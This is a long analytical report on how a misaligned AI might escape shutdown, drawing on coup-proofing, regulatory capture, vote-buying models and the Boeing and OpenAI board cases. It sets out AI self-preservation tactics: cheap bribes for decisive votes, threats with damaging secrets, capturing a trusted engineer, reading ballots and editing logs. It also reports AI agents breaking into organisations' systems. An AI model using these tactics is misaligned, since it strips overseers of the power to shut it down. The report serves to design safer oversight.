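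McMahon and Slantchev think the dilemma is usually stated too pessimistically. Officers considering a coup have to ask whether they could overthrow the government and whether they could then defeat its enemies. The stronger those enemies are, the less attractive a coup becomes, so a serious outside threat can make an army more loyal. By the same reasoning, an official who knew an AI was dangerous would hesitate to protect it, because they would have to live with whatever it did next, but that fear would not deter an official who had come to believe the AI was safe.

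An army can also betray a ruler by refusing to defend the government against an uprising. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason. Such armies often survive a change of government intact, so they have less reason to save the ruler. This refusal is more like failing to shut down a dangerous AI system than a coup is. It also suggests asking what each holder of shutdown authority would personally lose if the system stayed on, since someone who expected to lose little would have less reason to risk stopping it.

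Quinlivan also distinguishes the army, which endangers a ruler by acting, from the security services, which endanger a ruler by failing to do their work. Holders of shutdown authority are more like the security services. Rulers kept those services active by making several compete for the ruler's favour. Competing AI inspectors might likewise work harder to find misalignment, but inspectors rewarded for raising alarms would probably raise more false ones.

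### How far the comparison holds

Coup-proofing is meant to make joint action difficult, but a committee must act jointly to shut an AI down. If three of five members must agree, keeping them apart and suspicious of one another would therefore help the AI. Separation is much more useful when any one member can shut the AI down alone, because the members then resemble rival forces that can each block a coup. However, this arrangement also leads to more mistaken shutdowns.

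Another difference is that coup plotters know they are plotting, while an official with shutdown authority may not know that an AI is manipulating them. Security agencies can look for secret meetings, unexplained money and officers recruiting friends. An official whom an AI has persuaded with selective evidence may have no accomplices and nothing to hide, so questioning their loyalty would reveal very little. Investigators would learn more by finding out where the official's information came from and whether anyone had checked it without the AI's help.

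Appointing loyal officers would be a poor defence against a misaligned AI. A loyal officer may refuse a bribe to betray the ruler, but can be deceived as easily as anyone else. If the AI gains control of the leader, loyal subordinates may carry out the leader's orders without question. A better method to borrow from coup-proofing is to give the decision-maker separate reporting lines, because the AI would have to corrupt each one or find and corrupt a source they share.

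The evidence from coups also comes from institutions very unlike a company board. De Bruin studied armies, and she limits her conclusions to countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States. Her findings can suggest how people might behave when others try to divide or bypass them, but they cannot show how much safer five holders of shutdown authority would be than one.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) applies coup-proofing to AI more directly, though its main concern is people who use AI to seize power. It notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when plotters could keep other forces from intervening. It advises governments to coup-proof any single centralised AI project, buy military AI from several providers, and ensure that no one person directs enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

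Rival human forces consist of different people with different interests, but two guard forces or monitoring teams that ran on copies of the same AI model might share the same misaligned goal, even if they had separate chains of command. This makes it important to buy models from several providers.

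## What does regulatory capture teach about officials who depend on those they oversee?

Regulators often need information, expertise and cooperation from the companies they oversee. An official deciding whether to shut down an AI system would be in a similar position, because most of what anyone knows about a model comes from its developer. This dependence can lead to regulatory capture, which *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines as a process in which the regulated industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests.

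This is narrower than the sense of capture used so far, which covers anything that makes a holder of shutdown authority decide in the AI's favor. Suppose an AI deceives its developer, and the developer then sincerely assures the government that the system is safe. The AI would benefit, but Carpenter and Moss would not call this regulatory capture, because the company is not knowingly working against the public.

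### How companies win over regulators

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires regulation and runs it for its own benefit. On his theory, the groups with the most to gain and the lowest costs of political action should win. If a rule moves $10 million from ten million consumers to one company, each consumer loses a dollar and has little reason to fight it, while the company could profitably spend millions lobbying for it. A shutdown that removes a small risk from everyone is similar because the cost falls mainly on one developer and its customers.

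The public does sometimes win. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter cite the Superfund law of 1980, which Congress passed over the chemical industry's vehement objections after national coverage of the toxic waste at Love Canal. The harm at Love Canal was visible, though, while early signs of misalignment may have no victims for journalists to interview.

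A company has more to offer officials when they know something that the legislature does not. In a 1991 model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, an agency may discover that a company's costs are lower than it claims. The company profits if the agency keeps quiet, so it can share the profit with the officials. To prevent this, the legislature has to make reporting the truth worth at least as much to the officials as keeping quiet. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews related models in which the influence comes through jobs in the industry, selective information or coercion. A company doesn't need to bribe anyone if it produces the information itself and the regulator merely passes it on, which is closer to how governments learn about AI models.

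The legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes another method, in which companies submit too much information rather than hiding it. American agencies must consider every submission when they make rules, so an interest group can flood them with complex material. An AI could produce such material with very little effort, and in the persuasion experiments, making more claims made an AI more convincing. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, this would not help a company much once a shutdown order was in force, but it would help more while officials were still deciding whether the evidence justified one.

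Regulators may also come to share an industry's outlook. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) begins with Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, proposed a rule that defined late fees as interest, so that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its credit card business, applied to them. Twenty-five states supported Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. In 2003 the agency proposed to override more state laws and received over 2,700 comment letters. Most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the agency kept its central provision.

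An official who sincerely believes that what is good for banks is good for the country does not need to be bribed to favour them. According to ProMarket's summary of Kwak's account, regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social circle. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 studies, argues that in established democracies these social processes are usually a bigger threat than bribery.

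An AI system is unlikely to belong to an official's social circle, but its developers may. They probably also know far more about the system than the official does, and many have very high status, so they could argue the AI's case more convincingly than the AI itself could.

### A suspicious decision is not proof

Kwak does not claim to have proved that banks captured their regulators. There were plausible arguments for financial deregulation, such as that it would make credit cheaper, and he accepts that it is hard to show that, given what people could have known at the time, all of it was clearly against the public interest.

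Carpenter and Moss think scholars and journalists allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. They ask anyone claiming capture to give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, and then to show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it. In a much-quoted letter of 1892, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, told a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would come to take the railroads' view. The letter falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard because it is only evidence of what Olney expected the commission to do.

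Moss and Carpenter describe a better-known claim of capture that the evidence does not support. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the range of frequencies open to broadcasters, and every major interest group supported the refusal, including listeners and manufacturers. Later writers blamed established stations, which they said wanted to keep out competitors, but there is no evidence that the stations applied improper pressure.

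Moss and Carpenter also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Suppose a regulation brings benefits of 100 at a cost of 60. If industry influence reduces its value by 20, the public still gains 20, and the capture is weak. If influence reduces its value by 50, the public would be better off without the regulation or with a different agency, and the capture is strong. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture is rare.

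This is reassuring for regulators who make many decisions, because a few bad ones need not cancel the benefit of the rest. It is less reassuring for shutdown, where one missed stop could outweigh years of sensible work. The warning about evidence still applies fully, because an official who declines to stop an AI may have been deceived or may have made a reasonable judgement on weak evidence. Treating every such refusal as a sign of manipulation would push officials towards false stops.

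### Splitting the regulator

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that a government can make collusion between a company and its regulators harder by splitting tasks and monitoring tools among several self-interested regulators.

Suppose a company is hiding two damaging facts from the government. The company gains 10 if the government learns neither fact, 2 if it learns one, and nothing if it learns both. If a single regulator has found both facts, the company would pay up to 10 for that regulator's silence, so the government must offer a reward of at least 10 to keep the regulator honest.

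Now suppose two regulators each look for one of the facts, and neither knows whether the other has found anything. If the other has found nothing, a regulator's silence is worth 8 to the company, because the company's gain stays at 10 instead of falling to 2. If the other has already reported, silence is worth only 2. A regulator who wants to be sure the company will pay can therefore ask for no more than 2. The government can outbid the company by offering each regulator a reward of just over 2, or about 4 in total.

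The result depends on regulators making what Laffont and Martimort call safe offers, which the company would accept whatever its circumstances. A bolder regulator might ask for 8 and risk a refusal. On average, this earns more than asking for 2 if there is more than a 25% chance that the other regulator has found nothing. At 50%, asking for 8 earns 4 on average, so the government has to double both rewards and loses most of what it saved.

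Splitting information between regulators can also backfire if neither can recognise the problem from their own part. The company then needs only one regulator to keep quiet, and even two honest regulators may never share what they know. The same could happen in AI oversight if one team inspected a model's internal activity, another read its logs, and a shutdown required both to report a problem.

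Dividing authority among several regulators can also fail if a company can choose the most lenient one. In Kwak's account, the Office of Thrift Supervision, an American bank regulator, seems to have courted fee-paying institutions with the promise of lax regulation before the 2008 financial crisis. An AI developer might similarly move its computers to a country whose officials were reluctant to order a shutdown.

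### Boards, single heads and staff

A rough comparison of the banking agencies suggests that putting several people in charge of an agency is not enough to protect it from capture. One person headed the Office of Thrift Supervision and one headed the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, while boards ran the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. All four relaxed the capital requirements for complex financial products. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which has five members, let major investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they held, and it hardly used the new oversight powers it gained in return. Kwak does think that the thrift office, which had a single head, was perhaps the worst offender.

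Carpenter and Moss think the American case that comes closest to meeting their standard of proof involves another board, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until Congress abolished it. Even there, they have some doubts about the evidence.

Agencies with a single head also vary in how independent they are of the industries they regulate. Moss and Carpenter describe Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's finding that the Food and Drug Administration, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture had been much more independent of those industries than the federal firearms bureau had been of gun dealers. One person heads each of the four, so the number of leaders cannot explain the difference. Cuéllar attributes part of it to the scientific expertise that the more independent agencies had built up.

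These few agencies differ in many other ways, so they are not a fair test of boards against single heads. But they do suggest that an agency's staff may matter as much as the number of people in charge. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that in complex fields such as finance, even a regulator with perfect motives may lack the expertise to write good rules without the industry's help. Moss and Carpenter point out that dividing such a regulator could make things worse, because each part would have less capacity and would depend more on industry insiders.

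Suppose a well-staffed agency that decides alone would miss 10% of necessary shutdowns. By the earlier arithmetic, five weak agencies, any of which could order a shutdown, would miss 17% if an AI had a 70% chance of capturing each one independently. They would miss fewer than the well-staffed agency only if that chance fell below about 63%. And five agencies without their own experts would probably all ask the developer, so their mistakes would not be independent.

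Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue that the White House office that reviews federal regulations is hard to capture because it deals with every subject instead of one. A homeland security secretary has the same advantage over a specialised AI regulator, since AI companies would be one concern among many. But the secretary would know less about AI and would need someone to explain the evidence.

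### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner shows how this dependence can affect a decision about whether to stop something. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. This gives the FAA expertise it would struggle to hire, but the people who check a design are employees of the company that produced it.

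The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing raised the most that MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and extended the program to lower speeds. When Boeing settled a criminal charge in 2021, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about MCAS. That group set the training requirements for pilots. A jury later acquitted one of the two technical pilots of fraud. Airline manuals left MCAS out, so most pilots did not know it existed.

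On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond to a similar failure, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A congressional committee made the estimate public a year later.

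MCAS also brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the European Union and Britain followed on 12 March. That day the FAA's acting head said its review had found no basis for a grounding, and Boeing's chief executive called President Trump to assure him that the aircraft was safe. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, 135 days after the first crash, citing new satellite data and evidence from the Ethiopian crash site. The American grounding lasted twenty months.

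| Party | What it knew after the first crash | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | The full design and history of MCAS | Nothing by order, but it could advise airlines to stop flying the MAX |
| FAA | Boeing's submissions, crash data and its own risk estimate | All American MAX aircraft, and any others in American airspace |
| Foreign regulators | Largely what Boeing and the FAA had told them | The MAX in their own airspace |
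| Airlines | What the new directive and Boeing's bulletins said | Their own aircraft |

Having many regulators who could each ground the MAX clearly helped after the second crash. China could act without the FAA's agreement, and each grounding made it harder for the remaining regulators to wait. But no national regulator grounded the plane after the first crash. All of them had relied on the same certification, and most had accepted the same explanation, that pilots could manage the problem with the right procedure. Because the regulators shared these sources of error, having many of them added little protection.

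It is harder to say whether Boeing had captured the FAA. The deception over pilot training is good evidence of intent and action by Boeing employees, but the FAA's decision to keep the MAX flying after the first crash could have been an honest misjudgement about how well pilots would cope. The chief executive's telephone call also did not prevent the grounding. The case shows more clearly that officials, whatever their motives, can make a disastrous decision because the company they oversee controls what they know.

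Aviation regulators had some advantages that AI regulators may lack. Nobody can hide an airliner crash, and investigators could recover flight recorders that MCAS had no way to alter. With a misaligned AI, the main evidence may be logs that the system could have edited.

### Who holds the evidence about an AI system?

In 2026, developers made several of the main discoveries about AI agents' behaviour by searching their own records. As Perez recounts, OpenAI traced the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents four days after Hugging Face stopped it. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into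 real organisations' systems.

The companies deserve some credit for looking and publishing what they found. But an official with shutdown authority would not have known about Anthropic's incidents until the company searched for them, and could not easily have known whether the search was thorough. As AI systems take over more of this work, a misaligned model could help search the records of its own conduct, a risk Anthropic anticipates in its scaling policy.

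Outside experts can help only if they are independent. The economist Luigi Zingales asks whether industries can capture academic economists, whose advice regulators treat as neutral. AI researchers could have a similar conflict of interest if they hope to work for a developer or need its permission to study its models.

The developer also has strong reasons to keep a system running. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that, in the eleven months to August 2026, Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion, many with commitments lasting years. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public. Governments have an interest too, because they may depend on AI companies for their operations, investment and taxes. A misaligned AI may therefore not need to lobby anyone, because the developer's lobbyists, lawyers and customers could argue against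 a shutdown for commercial reasons without knowing that they were also serving the AI.

This is also much safer for the AI than approaching an official directly, because investigators who looked into the lobbying would find a company defending its revenue, which is legal and unsurprising.

Some critics conclude that developers should have no say at all. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a plan to halt dangerous AI is unworkable if it fails when one chief executive refuses. It also suggests that if Sam Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and Microsoft would oppose him and might replace him with someone who would keep the money coming in. If that is right, chief executives have less authority than they appear to, because they may be able to carry out only decisions that investors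 can tolerate.

That argument is persuasive against giving developers a veto, but refusing to listen to them would leave officials with very little evidence. Developers' interests also differ from a misaligned AI's, because a company wants revenue from a system it can control and has little to gain from one that might attack its customers or escape. Developers have paused work on their own models when they saw a serious risk. Their commercial interest is most useful to a misaligned AI while the danger is still uncertain, because what a company would lose by stopping is then much clearer than the harm it would risk by continuing.

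Governments can also act over a developer's objections. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez reports that the government cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

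The company had evidently not captured these officials, at least on this occasion. But outsiders could not judge who was right, because the government had not published its evidence. Anthropic then trained a classifier (a program that screens requests) to block the bypass, and the government let access return in stages until 1 July. Officials who could not test such a fix themselves would have to trust the developer or keep its models switched off.

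## Can the people who share the authority be bought off or set against each other?

Someone with shutdown authority could know that an AI system is dangerous and still leave it running because a deal makes that worthwhile. Political scientists call this elite bargaining, in which people trade consent that a ruler or policy needs for private benefits, such as a ministry, a contract or protection from prosecution. A misaligned AI could offer similar benefits to someone with this authority. If several people share the authority, the AI has more deals to make, but it can also exploit what each of them expects the others to do, and under some rules buying a committee takes less than buying one person.

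### Three supporters or three hundred

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), explains when leaders rely on private rewards. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. This coalition may be a few generals in a military dictatorship, or millions of voters for an elected president.

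Suppose a leader has $300 million to spend on staying in office. Split equally, it would give three supporters $100 million each, but 300 supporters only $1 million each. If the same money could fund a public project worth $2 million to every supporter, the leader would do better to build it with more than 150 supporters and to hand out cash with fewer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore expect leaders to rely less on private favours and provide more public goods as their coalitions grow.

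Supporters who are easy to replace also stay loyal for smaller rewards. If a challenger would pick a new coalition of three at random from a selectorate of 3,000, a supporter who deserts the current leader has a one in a thousand chance of a place in it.

The book's comparisons of countries support these predictions, but the political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the results disappear once the analysis controls properly for democracy. Even if they are right, a fixed budget divided among more people leaves less for each.

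For an AI that runs by default, the winning coalition is the group of holders who must decline to order a shutdown. Suppose there are five holders and the AI has a budget of 300. If any one holder can order a shutdown, the AI has to satisfy all five and can spend 60 on each. If three must agree, it only has to satisfy three and can spend 100 on each. If all five must agree, it can spend the whole 300 on one.

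Money has to be divided among the people being bribed, but much of what an AI could offer does not. A new cancer drug would be worth as much to each voter in a large country as to each member of a small committee. Sharing authority more widely therefore gives some protection against private bribes, but not against a system that is useful to everyone. A whole electorate could decide to keep a dangerous system because it is useful.

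### Buying a committee for almost nothing

Dal Bó (2004) shows in *Bribing Voters* that an outsider can sometimes buy a committee's decision for almost nothing, even if every member opposes it. In his example, a property developer wants three neighbours to sell their shared green space cheaply. The same reasoning applies to five directors who decide by majority whether to shut down an AI.

Suppose each director would suffer a loss of 100 if the system kept running. The AI promises each of them 1 for voting to keep it on, plus another 100 if that vote is decisive, which happens when exactly two of the other four also vote to keep it on. A director's payoffs are then:

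| Other directors voting to keep it on | What happens | Payoff from voting to keep it on | Payoff from voting to shut it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | It shuts down either way | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | This director decides | −100 + 100 + 1 = 1 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | It runs either way | −100 + 1 = −99 | −100 |

Voting to keep the system on is better by 1 in every row, so directors who care only about these payoffs will all vote that way, whatever they expect the others to do. When all five vote the same way, no single vote is decisive, so the AI never owes anyone the 100. It pays 5 in total for a decision that leaves the directors 500 worse off. One person holding the authority alone, with the same preferences, would have demanded at least 100.

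The scheme could work even if the directors fully understood it. If they agreed to vote for a shutdown, each would gain 1 by breaking the agreement, so only a binding agreement would help.

These promises fail if any one director can order a shutdown, because the system keeps running only if all five hold back. Every director is then decisive, and the AI has to pay just over 500. Under every other rule for five directors, including the two-of-five rule that did well in the earlier arithmetic, the promises cost almost nothing.

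One director whom nobody can bribe may be enough to change this. Suppose two of the five must agree to a shutdown, and one always votes for it. To block a shutdown, the AI then needs all of the other four, so each of them is decisive and the price rises to just over 400. Under a three-of-five rule, that director would not help, because the AI would need only three of the other four.

Dal Bó suggests his result helps explain why some interest groups gain so much from politicians while spending so little. He cites American data in which groups received political benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent on influence. This is weak evidence that anyone makes such offers, since the groups may have had other ways to influence politicians.

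A much simpler offer can exploit the same weakness. Suppose the AI offers each director a small favour for voting to keep it on, with nothing extra for a decisive vote. A director who thinks each colleague is equally likely to vote either way has a 37.5% chance of being decisive, so a vote for shutdown is worth 37.5 on average. If the director comes to think each colleague has a 90% chance of voting to keep the system on, the chance of being decisive falls to about 4.9%, and a favour worth 5 is enough to win their vote.

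*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* shows that bribing more members of a group makes each vote less likely to matter, so each member will accept a smaller bribe. The American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, convicted of jury tampering in 1964, seems to have understood this. The paper describes testimony that he tried to convince jurors he had already bought the panel. An AI could make the same claim to the people who share shutdown authority, even if it had bribed none of them.

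The favour also need not legally be a bribe. A director who votes for a shutdown and loses may expect colleagues to be unfriendly for months, and avoiding that could easily be worth 5 to the director.

### What raises the price

Promising extra for a decisive vote works only if the directors believe the AI will pay and the AI can see how each voted. The published version of *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) describes the ability to reward decisive votes differently as a key condition. If ballots are secret, the AI can reward directors only for the outcome, so it has to compensate three of the five in full, which costs just over 300.

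Secret ballots also prevent the public from blaming a director for a bad vote. Suppose that votes are public and that a director who votes to keep a dangerous system on suffers a personal loss, in reputation or conscience, whatever the committee decides. If that loss is 20, the AI can buy the committee by paying all five directors 20 each, or about 100 in total. If the loss is 200, the cheapest method is to pay three directors 300 each, or about 900 in total.

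Dal Bó therefore recommends secret voting unless the pressure on individual members is strong and well informed. When he wrote, votes were secret at the European Central Bank and public at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve. A vote on shutting down an AI would probably meet his exception only in part, because public anger at a director who kept a dangerous system running could be very strong, but the public might not know of the danger until it was too late.

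A committee also can't be sure its ballot is secret from an AI that runs its computers. Dal Bó notes that if the briber has a spy, open voting is better because the public then knows as much as the briber. Agent-4, which guards its company's network in *AI 2027*, could easily have been such a spy. Voting on paper in a room without computers would be a simple precaution.

Directors could also protect themselves with a binding contract that fined anyone who voted to keep the system on. Dal Bó thinks political parties partly serve this purpose because they can enforce deals among their members.

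His other remedy is to let the committee change its own rule. Before the main vote, the directors would vote secretly on whether keeping the system on should require everyone's consent. If any one director could force this change, the AI would have to compensate all five in full. If the change needed a unanimous vote, the AI would have to compensate only one director, for just over 100, to block it. Giving every director the power to force the change is very close to letting any one of them order a shutdown, and it likewise leads to more false stops.

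### A rival buyer

Dal Bó's main model has only one buyer. This may fit a shutdown decision, because the people who want the AI stopped may not know that it has approached anyone. If they know, they can compete with it.

*Buying Supermajorities* (1996), by the political scientists Tim Groseclose and James Snyder, considers two buyers who bid for votes one after the other. Suppose an AI makes the first offers to five directors who have no preference and decide by majority. A rival who wants a shutdown can then spend up to 12 to outbid it.

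If the AI pays only three directors, the rival can get the other two for almost nothing and needs just one more, so the AI must pay 12 to each of its three directors, or 36 in total. If it pays four, the rival has to win over two of them, so 6 each is enough and the total is 24. If it pays all five, the rival has to win over three, so 4 each is enough and the total is 20, which makes buying everyone cheaper than buying a bare majority.

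A unanimous vote to keep a system running is therefore not good evidence that the system is safe. All five directors may have found the evidence reassuring, or the AI may have bought all five votes because it expected someone to compete for them.

The rival still makes a large difference, because token payments far below 20 would have been enough without one. Dal Bó also finds that a second buyer ends nearly free capture, though such capture can survive if the second buyer faces even a small cost of competing. Most people who want a shutdown cannot and should not offer bribes, but they may be able to offer something legitimate, such as legal protection for an official who orders a shutdown in good faith.

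### Winning over the member whom others trust

An AI may not have to approach every member of a group if one of them can persuade the rest. In *Consensus Building* (2007), the economists Bernard Caillaud and Jean Tirole study how a project's sponsor can win a group's approval by giving information to a few key members, who then sway the others. They call this a persuasion cascade.

Suppose four of the five directors think there is a 30% chance that a system is dangerous, and each would vote to shut it down at anything above 20%. The fifth is an engineer who examines it for them. They believe that she would clear a safe system 90% of the time and a dangerous one only 20% of the time. If she clears this one, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

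(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.087

so all four vote to keep it on. But if the AI has captured the engineer and she would have cleared the system whatever she found, her verdict tells them nothing, and the chance is still 30%. The AI has captured one director and gained five votes. Letting any one director order a shutdown would not help, because all of them would rely on the same verdict.

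Caillaud and Tirole find that a sponsor does better when the members' interests are more alike, because each member has more reason to trust another's judgement. A committee of friends from the same company could be particularly easy to lead this way. A member with different interests might insist on seeing the evidence, which would be slower but harder for the AI to exploit.

### Punishing the first person to object

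Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, ask how rulers who impoverish their countries stay in power, as Mobutu did in the Congo for over three decades. Citizens have to cooperate to remove such a ruler. The ruler can prevent this by threatening to heavily tax whoever proposes it and give some of the revenue to the people whose help the proposer would need.

Suppose two groups would each gain 5 from removing a ruler who can take 10 from either of them. If one group calls for the ruler's removal, the ruler takes 10 from it and offers 6 to the other, which accepts because 6 is more than the 5 it would gain from the removal. Each group can foresee this, so neither speaks up. The ruler never has to carry out the threat, and an outsider might mistake the silence for consent.

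If two or more officials had to agree to a shutdown, an AI that held a damaging secret about each of them might threaten to use it against whoever proposed a shutdown first. It could also offer the others better service or credit for a discovery. This could work even if none of the officials liked the arrangement.

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats restraining a government as a coordination problem among citizens. Officials respect people's rights if they expect citizens to resist abuses together, but citizens find it hard to coordinate on their own because their situations differ. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast, 2005) reduces the problem to one sovereign and two citizens. The sovereign can abuse one citizen and share the proceeds with the other, who then has little reason to resist.

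Economists have tested a game based on this idea with real people. In the version used in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012), a leader can take 6 from a victim. Half is lost, and the leader keeps 2 and gives 1 to a beneficiary. Resisting has a cost, and the abuse fails only if the victim and the beneficiary both resist. A selfish beneficiary will not help, so the victim has no reason to resist.

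Leaders still divided the players at least half of the time when the game was repeated. Beneficiaries had a reason to resist, because they could be the next victims, but leaders could remember who had resisted and tended to choose those beneficiaries as their next victims. When Cason and Mui shuffled the players' labels every round so that a leader could not tell which beneficiary had resisted, beneficiaries were significantly more likely to resist.

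Private messages between the players also helped, even when they played the game repeatedly. The players could signal only whether they intended to resist, but this substantially reduced how often leaders divided them. In Cason and Mui (2015), *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, letting players write whatever they liked raised the rate of successful joint resistance from 15% to 58%. The messages have to stay private, because leaders who can read them use them to choose whom to target.

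This seems to contradict Dal Bó's result that talking does not help, but his committee members care only about their own losses and rewards. Some players in the experiments were apparently willing to give up money to stop an abuse, and talking let them identify one another. A board deciding about a dangerous AI would probably include a few such people.

In Cason and Mui (2015), *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, groups that took the place of individual players resisted about as often as individuals did, and leaders divided them about as often. So if a shutdown needs the agreement of two agencies, giving each agency a committee instead of a single head may not help them resist together.

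All of these results come from laboratory games with small stakes, so the percentages are weak evidence of how cabinet secretaries would behave. The results do suggest that officials who share shutdown authority should be able to talk freely where the AI cannot listen, and that someone should be able to propose a shutdown without the AI finding out who did.

### Could anyone trust an AI's offer?

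A ruler who takes power with the help of supporters has little reason to keep promises to them afterwards, so they want some way to punish a broken promise. Holders of shutdown authority can do this because they can still switch the AI off. Suppose the AI gains 10 from each month of running and gives up 2 in favours. It will keep providing the favours as long as a holder would otherwise shut it down.

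The AI would lose this reason to do the holders favours as soon as it expected that they could no longer shut it down. A holder who foresaw this should refuse the deal. But a holder who thought the danger was years away might accept the favours and plan to order a shutdown later, so the AI could benefit from encouraging that belief.

An AI that does favours in advance needs even less trust from the people it is trying to influence. If it has already doubled a company's revenue, it does not have to promise the chief executive anything, because the executive will expect more of the same. Such favours are also almost impossible to distinguish from the ordinary benefits of a good product.

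The AI could promise each director a large sum that is due only if that director's vote is decisive. It never has to pay that sum if its plan works, so it needs a reputation for keeping promises more than it needs money. Dal Bó assumes that the briber keeps its word, and suggests that a big company that deals with one legislature after another would want a reputation for doing so. No court would enforce a misaligned AI's promise, and the AI would have trouble building such a reputation, particularly if the directors were meeting because someone had caught it lying.

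A director who thought the AI might kill everyone also could not sensibly accept a payment to keep it running, because they might not live to spend it. These offers would mainly tempt directors who thought the danger was moderate or would fall on other people.

A threat works only if the holder believes it could still be carried out after the AI is off. The AI could make its threat quite credible by arranging for a damaging secret to go out automatically unless it kept cancelling the message. But a holder who gave in could not check that every copy of the secret was gone, so the AI could repeat the threat. That is a good reason to refuse the first time, though frightened people do not always think that far ahead.

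People can make much more credible offers than the AI can. A developer can sign a contract to build a data centre in a region that needs the investment, and a court will enforce it. As with lobbying, the developer would have its own commercial reasons to do this, so the AI would not have to promise anything.

### Five days at OpenAI

Outsiders can also pressure the people who share the authority after they have used it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed to reinstate him less than a week later. The case is relevant because a few people at a leading AI company used a clear legal power and could not make their decision last. The board did not order any AI system to stop, and as far as anyone knows, no AI system influenced its decision.

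OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a profit-making company, and its board had six members. Three worked there: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* says the outside directors had come to think Altman was too difficult to govern but lacked the votes to remove him. Sutskever reportedly gave them the fourth vote. They feared he might change his mind, so they acted quickly and in secret.

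On Friday 17 November, the board announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", as Protothema's *Is OpenAI melting down because it secretly created something really scary?* (2023) reported. The board gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and computing supplier, had learned of the decision only shortly before the public.

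On Saturday investors and senior staff began pressing for Altman's return. An executive told employees that the board had not dismissed him over wrongdoing or the company's safety practices. This made the decision harder to defend, because the board still had not explained what Altman had done.

By Sunday 19 November Altman was back at the company's offices to negotiate. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman*, reported that the effort made the AI researcher Gary Marcus feel "sick to his stomach". The talks failed, and that night the board appointed Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

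On Monday most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined as new directors.

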